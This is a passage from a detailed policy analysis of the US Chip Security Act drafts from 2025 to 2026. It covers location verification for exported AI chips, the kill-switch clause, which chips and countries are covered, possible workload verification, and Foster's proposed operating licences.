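Neither bill introduced in May 2025 mentioned kill switches or geofencing. Both would have ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included ways to slow or disable them. The July draft deleted that study and added a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermine its cybersecurity. The August draft kept the clause. By June 2026 the cybersecurity part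 covered only mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine cybersecurity, so it no longer covered those that would make a chip only slightly less secure.

This clause only prevents anyone from arguing that the Act obliges the Secretary to require a kill switch. It does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates its effect in describing it as explicitly forbidding kill switches. The June text also preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export control law, so BIS could still try to make a kill switch a condition of a particular licence.

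The difference matters to countries that host American chips, because a kill switch controlled from Washington could shut down a Malaysian hospital's or bank's computing during a trade dispute. The clause could reassure Malaysia somewhat, but Malaysia would be safer if the United States promised in an agreement not to disable chips there. The stricter bill that Foster plans for the new year would make such a promise harder to give, because chips would need a licence to operate.

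### Whether a built-in check adds a weakness

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* set out the best-known version of the security objection in August 2025. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). China's cyber regulator had just questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025).

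Reber argued that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability, whoever it is meant for, because an attacker who finds it gains the same access. He said good security uses several layers so that one failure does not expose the whole system, while a hardwired control creates a single point of failure that the owner cannot remove. He compared such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote for the customer's parking brake. He accepted software for diagnostics and monitoring when customers know about it and consent.

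Most of this argument concerns remote shutdown, and Reber did not discuss timed pings. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law applied the objection to the Chip Security Act itself. Its argument rests on four premises:

- American agencies and allies use the same chips as foreign buyers, so a flaw in the mechanism would affect government, military and infrastructure systems too.
- An attacker who found the flaw could obtain the chips' locations.
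- The attacker could also use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chips.
- Older chips would keep the flaw after regulators had updated the requirements.

The first premise is plausible if the mechanism is part of the chip's standard design, but weaker if the mechanism is software that a company installs only on exported chips. The premise about old flaws is strong for hardware, but a vendor can usually fix software if the owner installs the update.

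The claim about disabling chips depends heavily on the May 2025 text. The Center argued that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, and cited the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Studying such changes would not have required them, and the drafters had removed the study by July. The remaining, more modest risk is that a bug in the location software would give an attacker a way into the rest of the chip. Its severity depends on how much the software can do, since a program that only signs a random number offers an attacker less than one that can also change the chip's settings.

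The CAIS Action Fund replied that a ping-based check would use the attestation features already in Nvidia's chips. It said owners could see and control the software, which would run separately from their computing work and could not read their data or stop the chip. It concluded that the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That is probably right, but the check could still introduce software vulnerabilities, and an independent review of the code would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

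The reply also quotes Reber's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which Reber used to describe the features. A check required by law is not optional for the exporter, and a buyer who needs the chips has little choice either. Nvidia has since weakened its own distinction between optional software and hardware backdoors by requiring neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence.

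Both sides also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to decrypt users' communications through a feature called the Law Enforcement Access Field. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip. The flaw let users forge the field and keep their encryption while escaping the government's access, so it is closer to a smuggler defeating a location check than to a hacker breaking in through one. The Center incorrectly describes it as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access.

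The Clipper chip is better evidence about trust. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever used it. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association similarly warns that rushed and unproven security features in AI chips could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. The CAIS Action Fund answers that the Clipper programme was classified and had to read private messages to work, while a ping-based check could be public and would reveal only an approximate location. Foreign buyers might accept that distinction if they could inspect the software.

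Tech Policy Press raised a different risk, that a tracking system would create a worldwide record of sensitive sites. Even if Commerce left the chips unchanged and used only audits and company attestations, an attacker who stole the records could learn where the largest clusters were. Collecting less information would address this risk, but the assurances about software do not.

### Proving only that a chip is outside China

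A location check can collect less data by testing a narrower claim. Suppose China is the only destination of concern, and a data centre in Johor is checked using a landmark server in Singapore. In one design, the owner reports the street address and each chip's serial number to BIS. In another, BIS learns only that a chip with a particular device key was outside China on a particular date.

The second design needs a cut-off time. Leaving aside China's outposts in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese territory to Singapore is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal travels 1,800 km and back in 12 milliseconds:

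300 km per millisecond × 12 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,800 km

A correctly signed reply within 12 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside China. The server can report "passed" and discard the exact time. An exact time of 3 milliseconds would place the chip within 450 km of the server. A pass alone places it only within 1,800 km, an area 16 times as large, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur would give the same result as one in Johor.

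The server's operator still sees the exact delay, the network address and the number of keys. The owner could hide the address by sending replies through a relay. This would not help a smuggler, because a relay only adds delay. The delay is harder to hide, but the parties could choose an operator they both trust, or an auditor could confirm that the server deleted its measurements.

An address is more useful when chips stop replying, because BIS could not tell from device keys alone which building to inspect. The Malaysian government could hold the addresses and agree to release them, or send its own inspectors, after a confirmed failure. That would give Malaysia a real role in enforcement while keeping routine location data in the country.

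The narrow check also reveals more as the list of countries grows, and the June text lets the Secretary add any country. If the Secretary added Thailand, whose border is about 550 km from Singapore, the cut-off would have to fall below 4 milliseconds, and each passed check would locate the chip much more precisely.

A check of this kind seems to fit the June text but not the July 2025 draft, which still required the mechanisms to verify location. But even the June text would let the Secretary ask exporters for the location and user of every chip, so the government could get this information even if the check itself revealed very little.

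### Privacy and the three levels of joint use

| Clause | Allied use | Joint operation | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and cybersecurity duty | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Flexibility for local data laws | Provides for | Provides for, weakly | Leaves open |
| Section 1761(h) | Provides for | Provides for | Leaves open |
| Kill-switch and geofencing clause | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

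Of the five conditions, these clauses relate most directly to limited disclosure. The June text allows a check that meets this condition but does not require one, so partners would depend on Commerce's regulations or a separate agreement.

Limiting who learns a chip's location can also conflict with independent checking. If a chip replies to any government's landmark server, any government can estimate where it is, including one the owner doesn't want to know. A government could avoid this within its own country by requiring owners to pass on the messages, as Malaysia could with a company in Johor. Rivals would need an agreement that required owners on both sides to cooperate.

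The clauses give partners little shared control. The Secretary decides how much weight to give confidentiality and can release protected information in the national interest. An ally might accept that, but China would have no reason to, because the official with the power to release its data would work for its rival.

Under the Act, a European company's data could be stored in a US government record, but European officials would receive no information about data centres in the United States. The European Union could ask for equivalent information in exchange for its cooperation, but BIS would have to collect it under a different legal authority.

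Strong privacy rules matter more when the design allows claims about things other than location, because a signed statement about what a chip is computing could reveal far more than where it is. Commerce might add such claims through later enhancements. The duty to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity applies to those enhancements, so it would cover the most sensitive information, but the Secretary would still decide how much disclosure is too much.

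## Which chips and countries the requirement covers

The Chip Security Act identifies covered chips by their codes on the export control list that BIS keeps. A government considering whether to join the checks would have to read both the Act and the list to see which chips are covered, and BIS can change the list without consulting other countries.

### Coverage by export control code

The U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 covered chips under codes 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers under codes 4A090 and 4A003.z, and products under any successor or similar code. The ".z" ending marks products that BIS lists under another heading but that meet the performance limits for 3A090 or 4A090. The House China Select Committee's published copy of the companion bill starts with the same two chip codes.

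BIS decides whether a chip belongs under 3A090 mainly by its speed. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Under the limits that BIS set in October 2023, a score of 4,800 is enough to qualify, and some slower chips qualify because their performance is high for their area. The Act doesn't contain these numbers, so if BIS raised the limit to 10,000, the Act would probably cover fewer chips without a vote in Congress.

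The export classification codes are American, but the performance score can be calculated for a Huawei chip as well as for an Nvidia one. Governments that wanted a common definition could agree on a score without using the codes.

The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 replaces 3A001.z and 4A003.z with 5A002.z (encryption products) and "related" .z codes. It also adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", regardless of their code. Commerce might use that phrase to cover chips just below the limits, such as the H20.

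### The narrowing to data-centre chips

Nothing in the May 2025 bill limited it to data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300, so an exporter would have needed a location check for it. The drafters dealt with this in stages:

| Text | Codes named | Limit to data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | None |
| July and August 2025 drafts | The same | Commerce may narrow coverage to products "marketed" for AI data centres |
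| June 2026 amendment | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z codes and similar items | Commerce must keep coverage to products "designed or marketed" for data centres |

The bill introduced in May contained no exclusion for consumer hardware, though its sponsors may have intended one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the bill as explicitly excluding such hardware and reports supporters' claim that the scope was always limited to data-centre chips.

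Adding the word "designed" makes the requirement harder to avoid, because a seller can change its marketing more easily than its chip. Under the 2025 drafts, a company might have avoided the requirement by advertising a powerful chip for workstations. The test still depends on the seller's product, not the buyer's use of it, so a firm that filled a warehouse with gaming cards to do AI work would be outside the scheme.

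The June text also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose processors in every computer, and network switch chips whose main job is to route traffic. These exclusions make little difference to catching smugglers, because a check on the AI chips in a server locates the whole machine, including its other processors. They could matter more in an agreement to limit AI training, because developers need fast switches to join thousands of chips into one cluster, and counting an owner's switches would help to estimate how large a cluster the owner could build.

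The requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 would not need a chip security mechanism while it stayed with the same user, but it would need one if its owner sold it to someone else after the rule took effect. The Secretary of Commerce's separate power to verify locations covers all exported chips, including those exported before the rule took effect.

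### Chips inside the United States

Unlike all the 2025 versions, the June text provides that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to "any covered integrated circuit products in the United States".

Like the clause on kill switches, this clause is not a ban, but the rest of the Act gives Commerce almost no power to regulate chips inside the United States. An export or a foreign transfer triggers the main requirement, and the power to verify locations covers exported chips. The Secretary could also keep a record of chips in the United States, but could demand information only about chips going abroad. The 2025 versions lacked the clause but had the same limits.

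This coverage is enough for allied use and for a joint scheme with the European Union that covers only chips in third countries. A scheme under the Act that also covered data centres in Europe would not cover those in Virginia.

The Act does not meet the condition of reciprocity between the United States and China, which requires the rule to bind chips on both sides. It does not forbid mutual verification, but Commerce could not use it to make an American data centre answer messages from a Chinese landmark server or admit Chinese inspectors. Congress would have to pass another law to require either. A similar law, passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets international inspectors visit private American plants and lets the government seek a search warrant if an owner refuses.

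The obstacle to covering chips in the United States is mainly legal. Chip designers sell much the same products at home and abroad, so chips in Virginia would often have the same kind of device key as those in Johor. Congress could add the domestic chips to a scheme later without anyone having to replace them.

The exemption also leaves a gap that smugglers could use. They could buy servers from an American dealer and ship them abroad under false papers, and the chips would not have needed a location verification mechanism when the dealer sold them. If the check depends on software that the exporter installs, those chips may never have had it.

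### Destinations of concern

The requirement covers exports to every foreign country, including close allies. A chip sold to Canada would need a mechanism that can show it has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

The June text uses section 126.1 of the State Department's arms export regulations to identify the countries under an arms embargo. The section has long listed China, Iran and North Korea, but also countries such as Iraq and Lebanon, to which the United States allows some arms sales. Commerce might have to decide whether a partial restriction counts as an embargo.

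The text sets no criteria for which countries the Secretary can add, and it provides no hearing or right of appeal. In principle, a partner country could be added.

Governments that share a scheme may disagree about which countries belong on such a list. The United States has an arms embargo on Cuba, but the European Union does not. If a Spanish company moved covered chips to Havana without American permission, BIS would treat that as diversion to a destination of concern, while Spanish officials might see only a possible breach of their own licensing rules. The two governments could disagree about whether anything was wrong even if they ran the same landmark servers and got the same readings.

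The Secretary could reduce disagreements with partners over which countries to cover by adding countries that a partner worries about, but could not remove a country while it was under embargo. Unless Congress changed the definition, a list that the United States and the European Union agreed on could be longer than the American one but not shorter.

An agreed list is harder to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that maintains a common list of sensitive goods, decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. The US can quickly add a country to its own list, which is useful when smugglers switch routes. Under an agreed list, partner countries give up that speed in exchange for knowing that the rules will not change suddenly.

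Because China is on the American list, mutual verification between the United States and China would instead need a list of the sites where owners declare their chips to be, and a check on whether each chip is there.

The Act also addresses China outside the list. The August 2025 House draft names China in its opening statement on smuggling, and the June 2026 text would require a yearly report on how the Chinese military's rocket force uses AI. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the Chinese government agreed to location checks, it would almost certainly want them to be based on a separate agreement.

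### Chips designed outside the United States

If Nvidia's chips come with location checks and a foreign competitor's do not, some buyers may choose the competitor. CSIS argues that the Act could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel that can present themselves as neutral. It compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

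The comparison is good evidence that allies dislike depending on equipment another government might control, but weaker evidence that they would stop buying American AI chips. CSIS names no European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's best, and it concedes that European and Israeli firms might benefit without being technically superior. A Chinese supplier may be a more realistic alternative for some buyers.

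The July 2025 draft substitute addressed foreign competition through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. BIS applies the rule when a product meets two conditions. The product must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory that depends on equipment made with them, and its destination or user must be one the rule covers. The maker or seller then needs the same permission as an American exporter would.

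Suppose a French company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it with American machines, and a buyer in Malaysia orders 5,000. Under a suitable version of the rule, Commerce could require a chip security mechanism on those chips too, without the agreement of France, Taiwan or Malaysia.

The rule works through factories, so its effectiveness depends on how well they know their customers. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Act itself would place no duty on TSMC, because it exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them.

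The July and August 2025 drafts would have let the Secretary issue such a rule to prevent diversion, protect the competitiveness of American chips or otherwise achieve the Act's goals. If the rule failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips, the Secretary could have waived any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

The June 2026 text no longer mentions the rule by name, though BIS would keep its existing power to use it. The waiver remains, and the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy before finding that:

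- the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with national security interests;
- the use of "any and all authorities" under the Export Control Reform Act has not solved the problem of foreign chips outside the requirements.

Because "and" joins the three findings, the Secretary would have to make all of them. The Secretary would also have to give Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. The last finding seems to require the Secretary to try the foreign direct product rule first, or at least explain why it would not work.

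Other governments could influence a waiver indirectly. If Japan and the European Union put equivalent checks on their own companies' chips, American firms would have trouble arguing that the checks put them at a disadvantage. Under the text, however, foreign chips count if they are "not covered by the requirements of this section", so a chip covered by a Japanese rule would still count.

A waiver could also end a scheme shared with a partner. The Secretary could waive "any requirements" and would have to notify only Congress, so a partner that had built landmark servers or hired inspectors might learn of the waiver from news reports.

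Joint use is possible under both the foreign direct product rule and the waiver, but neither is a good basis for it. The rule relies on American jurisdiction instead of a partner's consent, and the waiver lets the US government drop the checks when they become too costly for American companies.

### What other governments would get

The sponsors hoped that location checks would lead to larger chip shipments to partners, but this hope appears only in the non-binding opening statements of the 2025 texts. The June 2026 text omits those statements.

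The operative clauses offer less:

| Text | Easier access for partners | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Yearly recommendations, starting within two years, on more flexible controls for countries that receive chips with secondary mechanisms | Advice to Congress |
| July and August 2025 drafts | The same for chips with enhanced mechanisms, and possibly faster licensing | Advice, and an incentive that Commerce would design |
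| June 2026 amendment | Any recommendations on flexibility within 210 days, and again in later reports on enhancements | Advice to Congress |

A partner country would learn of Commerce's first recommendations sooner under the June text, since the May bill allowed Commerce two years to make them. But Commerce could conclude that no change was needed, and no version sets a quota, a licensing deadline or a right to buy. If Malaysia accepted pings from an American contractor in the hope of faster deliveries, the Act would give it no enforceable right to them.

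The Act supports allied use mainly through this bargain, which is weak. A government that wanted a firm exchange would have to negotiate one separately.

No version gives other governments a say in the rules or a right to be consulted. The May 2025 bill required the Secretary of Commerce to coordinate some of the work with the Secretary of Defense, and the 2025 drafts added consultation with the public. The June text requires consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, as did the March committee text quoted by Rehman. The June text also lists supply chain companies, technical experts, academics and research organisations among those to consult.

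Commerce must seek input from "relevant stakeholders". The categories listed after that phrase are examples, so foreign governments can be consulted even though the list doesn't name them. A Malaysian ministry could also comment on the draft regulations and raise its concerns with the State Department. A foreign chipmaker has a clearer place in the process than its government because it belongs to the supply chain.

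CSIS recommends giving allies a larger role. It wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a review of the technology with industry and allies before Congress mandates anything. It also favours voluntary checks under standards aligned between the United States and its partners, with easier access to chips for companies that take part. Partners would then have a method they had helped to test, though it would not cover smugglers.

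### The Action Plan and allied controls

The AI Action Plan covers allies in more detail than the Act does, though mostly as countries expected to follow American policy. Besides recommending that the government explore location verification, it has a section on aligning protection measures worldwide. The White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell adversaries what American companies could not. If allies made such sales anyway, the plan proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise countries for their trade with a third country.

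The plan also recommended that the State Department lead a diplomatic strategy for an AI alliance whose members would have complementary controls. The White House preferred agreements among smaller groups of countries to relying only on multilateral treaty bodies. That preference suits joint operation with a few partners better than a system under an international agency. The White House also called on Commerce and Defense to work with allies on developing new controls, which is closer to shared rule-making than anything in the Act.

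The July draft of the Act, written eight days before the plan came out, already contained the foreign direct product rule but nothing like the proposed alliance. Congress has taken up alignment in a separate bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its opening statement, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is that the United States and its allies together have an advantage in the technologies behind advanced computing, including the equipment and software for designing and producing chips.

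## Whether the requirement could grow beyond location

A requirement to check where chips are could grow in three ways. The law could let the Commerce Department add requirements. The chips could accept updates that enable them to meet those requirements. The signed reply that a chip sends to a landmark server could also include other claims, such as which software the chip is running. Any one of these can exist without the other two. For example, Congress could authorise checks on what chips compute even if the chips already abroad can't report it.

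If governments one day want to limit AI training together, they would need the requirement to cover more than location, since they could learn little about compliance from location alone. Foreign buyers may want to prevent that expansion.

### What workload verification would show

Cotton's May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", a term it did not define. A workload is the job that a chip or cluster is running. Verifying it means confirming a claim about the job, for example that a cluster did not run a training job above an agreed size.

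Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without telling both of them. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia H100s would need most of a year to reach the limit, even at full speed:

10^26 ÷ (4,000 × 990 × 10^12 per second) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Real training runs are slower than that, though using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time. An inspector who knew only that the site had 4,000 chips, and that those chips were not working with chips elsewhere, could rule out a violation for several months. With 40,000 chips the same run would take 29 days, and the owner could finish it between two quarterly inspections.

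For a cluster of that size, the governments would need a record of what the chips did. In one possible design, each chip counts its operations and regularly signs the total, along with a fingerprint of the program it ran. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents.

The owner could try to get around the limit by splitting up the job. Twelve jobs of 10^25 operations, each starting from the model the previous one saved, add up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, although each is well under the limit. The record would therefore need a fingerprint of the model at the start and end of each job, so that a checker could link the jobs.

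The owner could also train on chips that are missing from the record. Location checks and chip counts limit how much computing could go unrecorded this way. If 500 of the H100s sent no totals for 30 days, they could have done at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations, just over 1 percent of the limit. The governments could tolerate a gap of that size, but not a whole undeclared data centre.

### From "shall" to "may"

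The U.S. Senate bill of May 2025 gave Commerce a year to assess which mechanisms to add to the location check. Besides workload verification, Commerce had to examine protection against tampering, ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and any other suitable method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". It also had to assess what each method would cost, whether it would slow the chips or make them less secure, and how much defeating it on a large scale would cost.

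Most of the listed purposes for the new mechanisms concerned export controls, such as identifying smuggling intermediaries, but the last was "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. That would have covered checking compliance with an agreement with China to limit AI training. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, Commerce had to require it within two years of finishing the assessment, but the Secretary could avoid this duty by finding none appropriate.

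The July 2025 draft removed workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the study, and the August House draft also left them out. Neither draft contains an explanation. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the bill's deadlines, and the same pressure may have led to these deletions.

The August draft kept the open-ended objective and would have made the duty stricter by requiring the Secretary to mandate any enhancement the assessment identified, without a separate finding that it was appropriate. However, it referred to "enhancements" to the location mechanism, where the May bill had "additional mechanisms". A check on training jobs is hard to describe as an improvement to a location check, unless it is an extra claim in the same signed reply. The August draft was also unfinished, as it gave Commerce two years to do the assessment but one year to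 report the results.

By June 2026 the open-ended objective was also gone. In its place, the U.S. House amendment lists American technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry feedback, alongside the purposes related to smuggling. Under the amendment, the Secretary "may" require enhancements.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named methods to study | Protection against tampering, workload verification, ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Protection against tampering | Protection against tampering |
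| Other methods | Any that would prevent unauthorised use, access or exploitation | The same | The same |
| Purposes beyond export controls | Any national security or foreign policy objective | The same | Technology leadership, orderly implementation, industry feedback |
| Duty to adopt | Must require what the Secretary finds appropriate | Must require any enhancement identified | May require enhancements or additional mechanisms |
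| First assessment due | 1 year after enactment | 2 years | 2 years |

The June text still leaves Commerce some ways to go beyond location. The study can include other methods of preventing unauthorised use, and "use" is broader than location. The Secretary can require "additional mechanisms" as well as improvements to the existing ones, including to improve compliance with the Export Control Reform Act. If Commerce made a limit on training a condition of export licences, breaking the limit would violate that Act, so a check on training jobs would improve compliance.

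The June text also suggests that verification could extend to who uses the chips. Commerce's first assessment must look for mechanisms that can verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed". "Accessed" could cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor and never moves them. The word doesn't appear in the main requirement, which concerns only diversion.

Congress is adding rules that a location check cannot verify. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, with language aimed at Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad. Commerce's rule of November 2026 has a similar aim. To enforce either, officials need to know who the customers are, not how large a training job is. Customer records would show this better than any data a chip could sign.

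If the President signed the June text in late December 2026, the first assessment of enhancements would be due by December 2028, with further ones each year until December 2031. The Secretary would have two years after each assessment to impose new requirements, so the last two-year period would end by December 2033. New requirements, like the main one, would not apply to chips abroad that stayed with the same user.

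The May 2025 bill came closest to allowing checks on compliance with an international agreement about AI training, because it authorised mechanisms for foreign policy purposes. But it covered only exported chips, so it could not have given China evidence about data centres in Virginia. The June text leaves such checks open at all three levels of joint use.

The final wording may differ again. Faisal reports that the negotiators still needed only Senator Scott's approval to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, and that they expected to release the package within days. Two descriptions of the Act do not go beyond location. Faisal writes that it would lead to "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips abroad, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, said that chips leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

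### Techniques feasible on the date of enactment

Since May 2025, every version has limited the main requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Read literally, this excludes any technique that becomes feasible later. If a company demonstrated a better way to protect device keys while Commerce was still studying the options, Commerce could describe it to Congress but could not base the main requirement on it. If the bill were enacted in 2026, the same limit would still apply to a rule that Commerce rewrote in 2030.

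Limiting the requirement to existing methods speeds up the first round of checks. Without the limit, a company could argue in every consultation that a better method was two years away and that the government should wait. The limit also keeps costs predictable, since Commerce cannot order companies to invent new methods.

The CAIS Action Fund describes how an argument for waiting can become circular. Trade associations want companies to validate location checks "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect, but nobody can do that without deploying the checks around the world. The Fund also reports that Nvidia called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This helps the sponsors, although a method that a company could develop may not be ready by a particular date. That difference matters less now that Nvidia has used Fleet Intelligence more widely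 since November.

The December 2026 cutoff disadvantages methods that do not exist yet. For example, the Secretary could in principle accept a monitoring device that rival governments had built together, but Commerce could not make it part of the main requirement unless someone had shown by then that it worked.

Commerce could still adopt the device as an enhancement, since no version applies the date limit to enhancements. This makes the change from "shall" to "may" more important. The May 2025 bill limited the first round of checks to existing techniques but required Commerce to add better ones when it found them. Under the June text, the first round could stay in place for as long as successive Secretaries were satisfied with it.

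Commerce could also try to get around the date limit by requiring a newer technique in individual licences, but that would not cover chips that buyers can import without a licence.

### The clause on physical changes to hardware

The May 2025 bill did not limit the changes Commerce could require to chips. The July and August drafts added that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to mandate a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". The June 2026 amendment reworded the clause to cover a location mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware".

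The June wording is clearer. A ping-based check depends on a key stored in the chip, so an opponent could have argued that it was hardware-based and that the 2025 clause applied. The June wording plainly allows checks that use keys already in the chip, because they don't require anyone to alter it.

Like the clause on kill switches, this clause limits what the Act requires of the Secretary but does not forbid anything. It covers only location mechanisms, so it does not apply to a hardware feature for checking training jobs. Commerce could in principle use its power over enhancements to require physical changes, though a cautious official might avoid doing so because the clause shows what Congress did not want to order.

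There are good reasons for such a clause. Software can run on chips already in service, while a new circuit takes years to become common. Using existing keys also saves the cost of a redesign. Buyers may find software easier to trust because they can have experts examine it and can remove it if the terms change, whereas they may wonder what else a permanent circuit does.

The main disadvantage is that protecting device keys better requires a physical change to the chip. An agreement between the United States and China would need better-protected keys than an anti-smuggling check does, and every chip sold without them would remain a weak point until its owner replaced it.

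How long that would take depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose that chips last five years and that stronger keys go into every new chip from 2030. If companies sell the same number of chips each year, 40 percent of those in use will have the stronger keys after two years. If sales double every year, the numbers sold in the last five years are in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the share is much higher:

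(8 + 16) ÷ (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 24 ÷ 31, or about 77 percent

Rapid growth would therefore shorten the wait considerably. The remaining 23 percent would be older, slower chips, so they would matter less in an agreement that limits computing power than in one that counts chips.

The clause might also affect separate monitoring devices. Covered products include whole computers as well as chips, so installing a monitoring device inside a server could count as a physical change to the product. Attaching one to the network cable outside the server probably would not.

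### Updating chips that are already abroad

A vendor can change what chips report long after selling them, without new hardware. Nvidia will do this by requiring neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool many of them did not have when they bought their chips. Operators have reason to comply because they need Nvidia's support and will want to buy its next chips.

Nvidia's announcement of that requirement covered more than location. Martin reports that Nvidia also plans to apply Commerce's new rules on remote access to servers worldwide, and has set up a team for national security and global intelligence. Fleet Intelligence would not be enough to enforce those rules, because the telemetry and delay measurements that EconoTimes describes do not identify the customer renting a chip. Power use could give a rough idea of the workload.

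An owner with something to hide could refuse an update or keep the chips offline. The CAIS Action Fund says the Act would use on-site audits for data centres that are kept offline for good reasons. If the chips kept signed records of past jobs, auditors could also copy them during a visit, so being offline would not rule out workload verification.

The Act gives Commerce little power to order updates for chips that stay where they are, but a foreign government has more power over chips on its own territory. Malaysia, for example, could require every data centre in the country to install an update, whether or not the chips had changed hands since they arrived. If several governments later agreed on a broader check, each could use its own law to apply it to the chips on its territory, as long as the vendor supplied the update.

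### Adding claims to the signed reply

When a chip signs a landmark server's random number, it could sign other information at the same time, with the same key:

location reply = signature on (random number)

extended reply = signature on (random number + fingerprint of the firmware + operations since the last reply)

The server can time a reply that includes added claims in the same way as a location reply, so a government could add claims without replacing the landmark servers or issuing new keys. The difficulty is ensuring that the added claims are true, because the signature shows only which chip made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the firmware counts only half the operations, the chip will sign the wrong total, and the signature will still be valid.

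Claims about firmware would be the easiest to add, because Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service already checks them. Checking firmware would also support other claims, such as how many operations a chip has performed. If outside experts had confirmed that a firmware version counts operations correctly, a fingerprint matching that version would show that the chip was running it. This works between allies that trust the chip's maker. China would have less reason to accept it for chips in Virginia, because a hidden circuit could report the approved fingerprint while the chip ran something else.

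None of the texts mentions what a chip's reply would contain. Commerce could adopt a format with room for extra fields, which would add very little burden, or one that allows only a location claim. If it accepted audits or company attestations instead, there might be no signed reply to extend. Inspectors and companies can also report on workloads, but other governments would then have to trust those reports or get access to the site.

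### Foster's plan for operating licences

Representative Foster plans a bill for the new year that would go much further than a location check. According to Newsroom America's summary of an interview with him, a chip would have to verify its operating licence before it could connect. He has described the bill only in outline, and no text seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Before the interview, Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill directing regulators to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and one to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking part.

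An operating licence would probably work in the opposite direction from a location check. An authority could sign a message such as "chip 4711 may run until 31 March", and the chip would verify the signature before working. The chip would need the authority's public key and firmware that prevents it from working without a valid licence.

Foster's two descriptions, a chip that cannot boot and a chip that cannot connect, may have different consequences. The first chip is useless, but the second might still work alone, depending on what "connect" means. If it means connecting to other chips, an unlicensed owner could run small jobs but could not build a cluster to train a large model. If it means connecting to the internet, a smuggler with a private network might not be affected.

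A licence could carry any condition the issuer chose, including the chip's location, its user or the size of its jobs. This would make it the most adaptable of the mechanisms under discussion, and it could enforce a limit on training as well as detect a breach. It would also give the issuer the power that the Act's clause on kill switches was meant to exclude. A later law would override that clause, so a country that accepted location checks because of the clause would have no guarantee against Congress adding licences in 2027.

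### Why the same flexibility attracts and deters

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur buys 1,000 chips in 2027 and agrees to a check that shows only that they are outside China. In 2029 Commerce decides that newly exported chips must also report what software they run. The bank's existing chips are unaffected, but it had planned to double its cluster in 2030, and the new chips would have to meet the new rule. The bank would have to accept the broader check or switch suppliers, which would be expensive because it would need to rewrite software and retrain staff.

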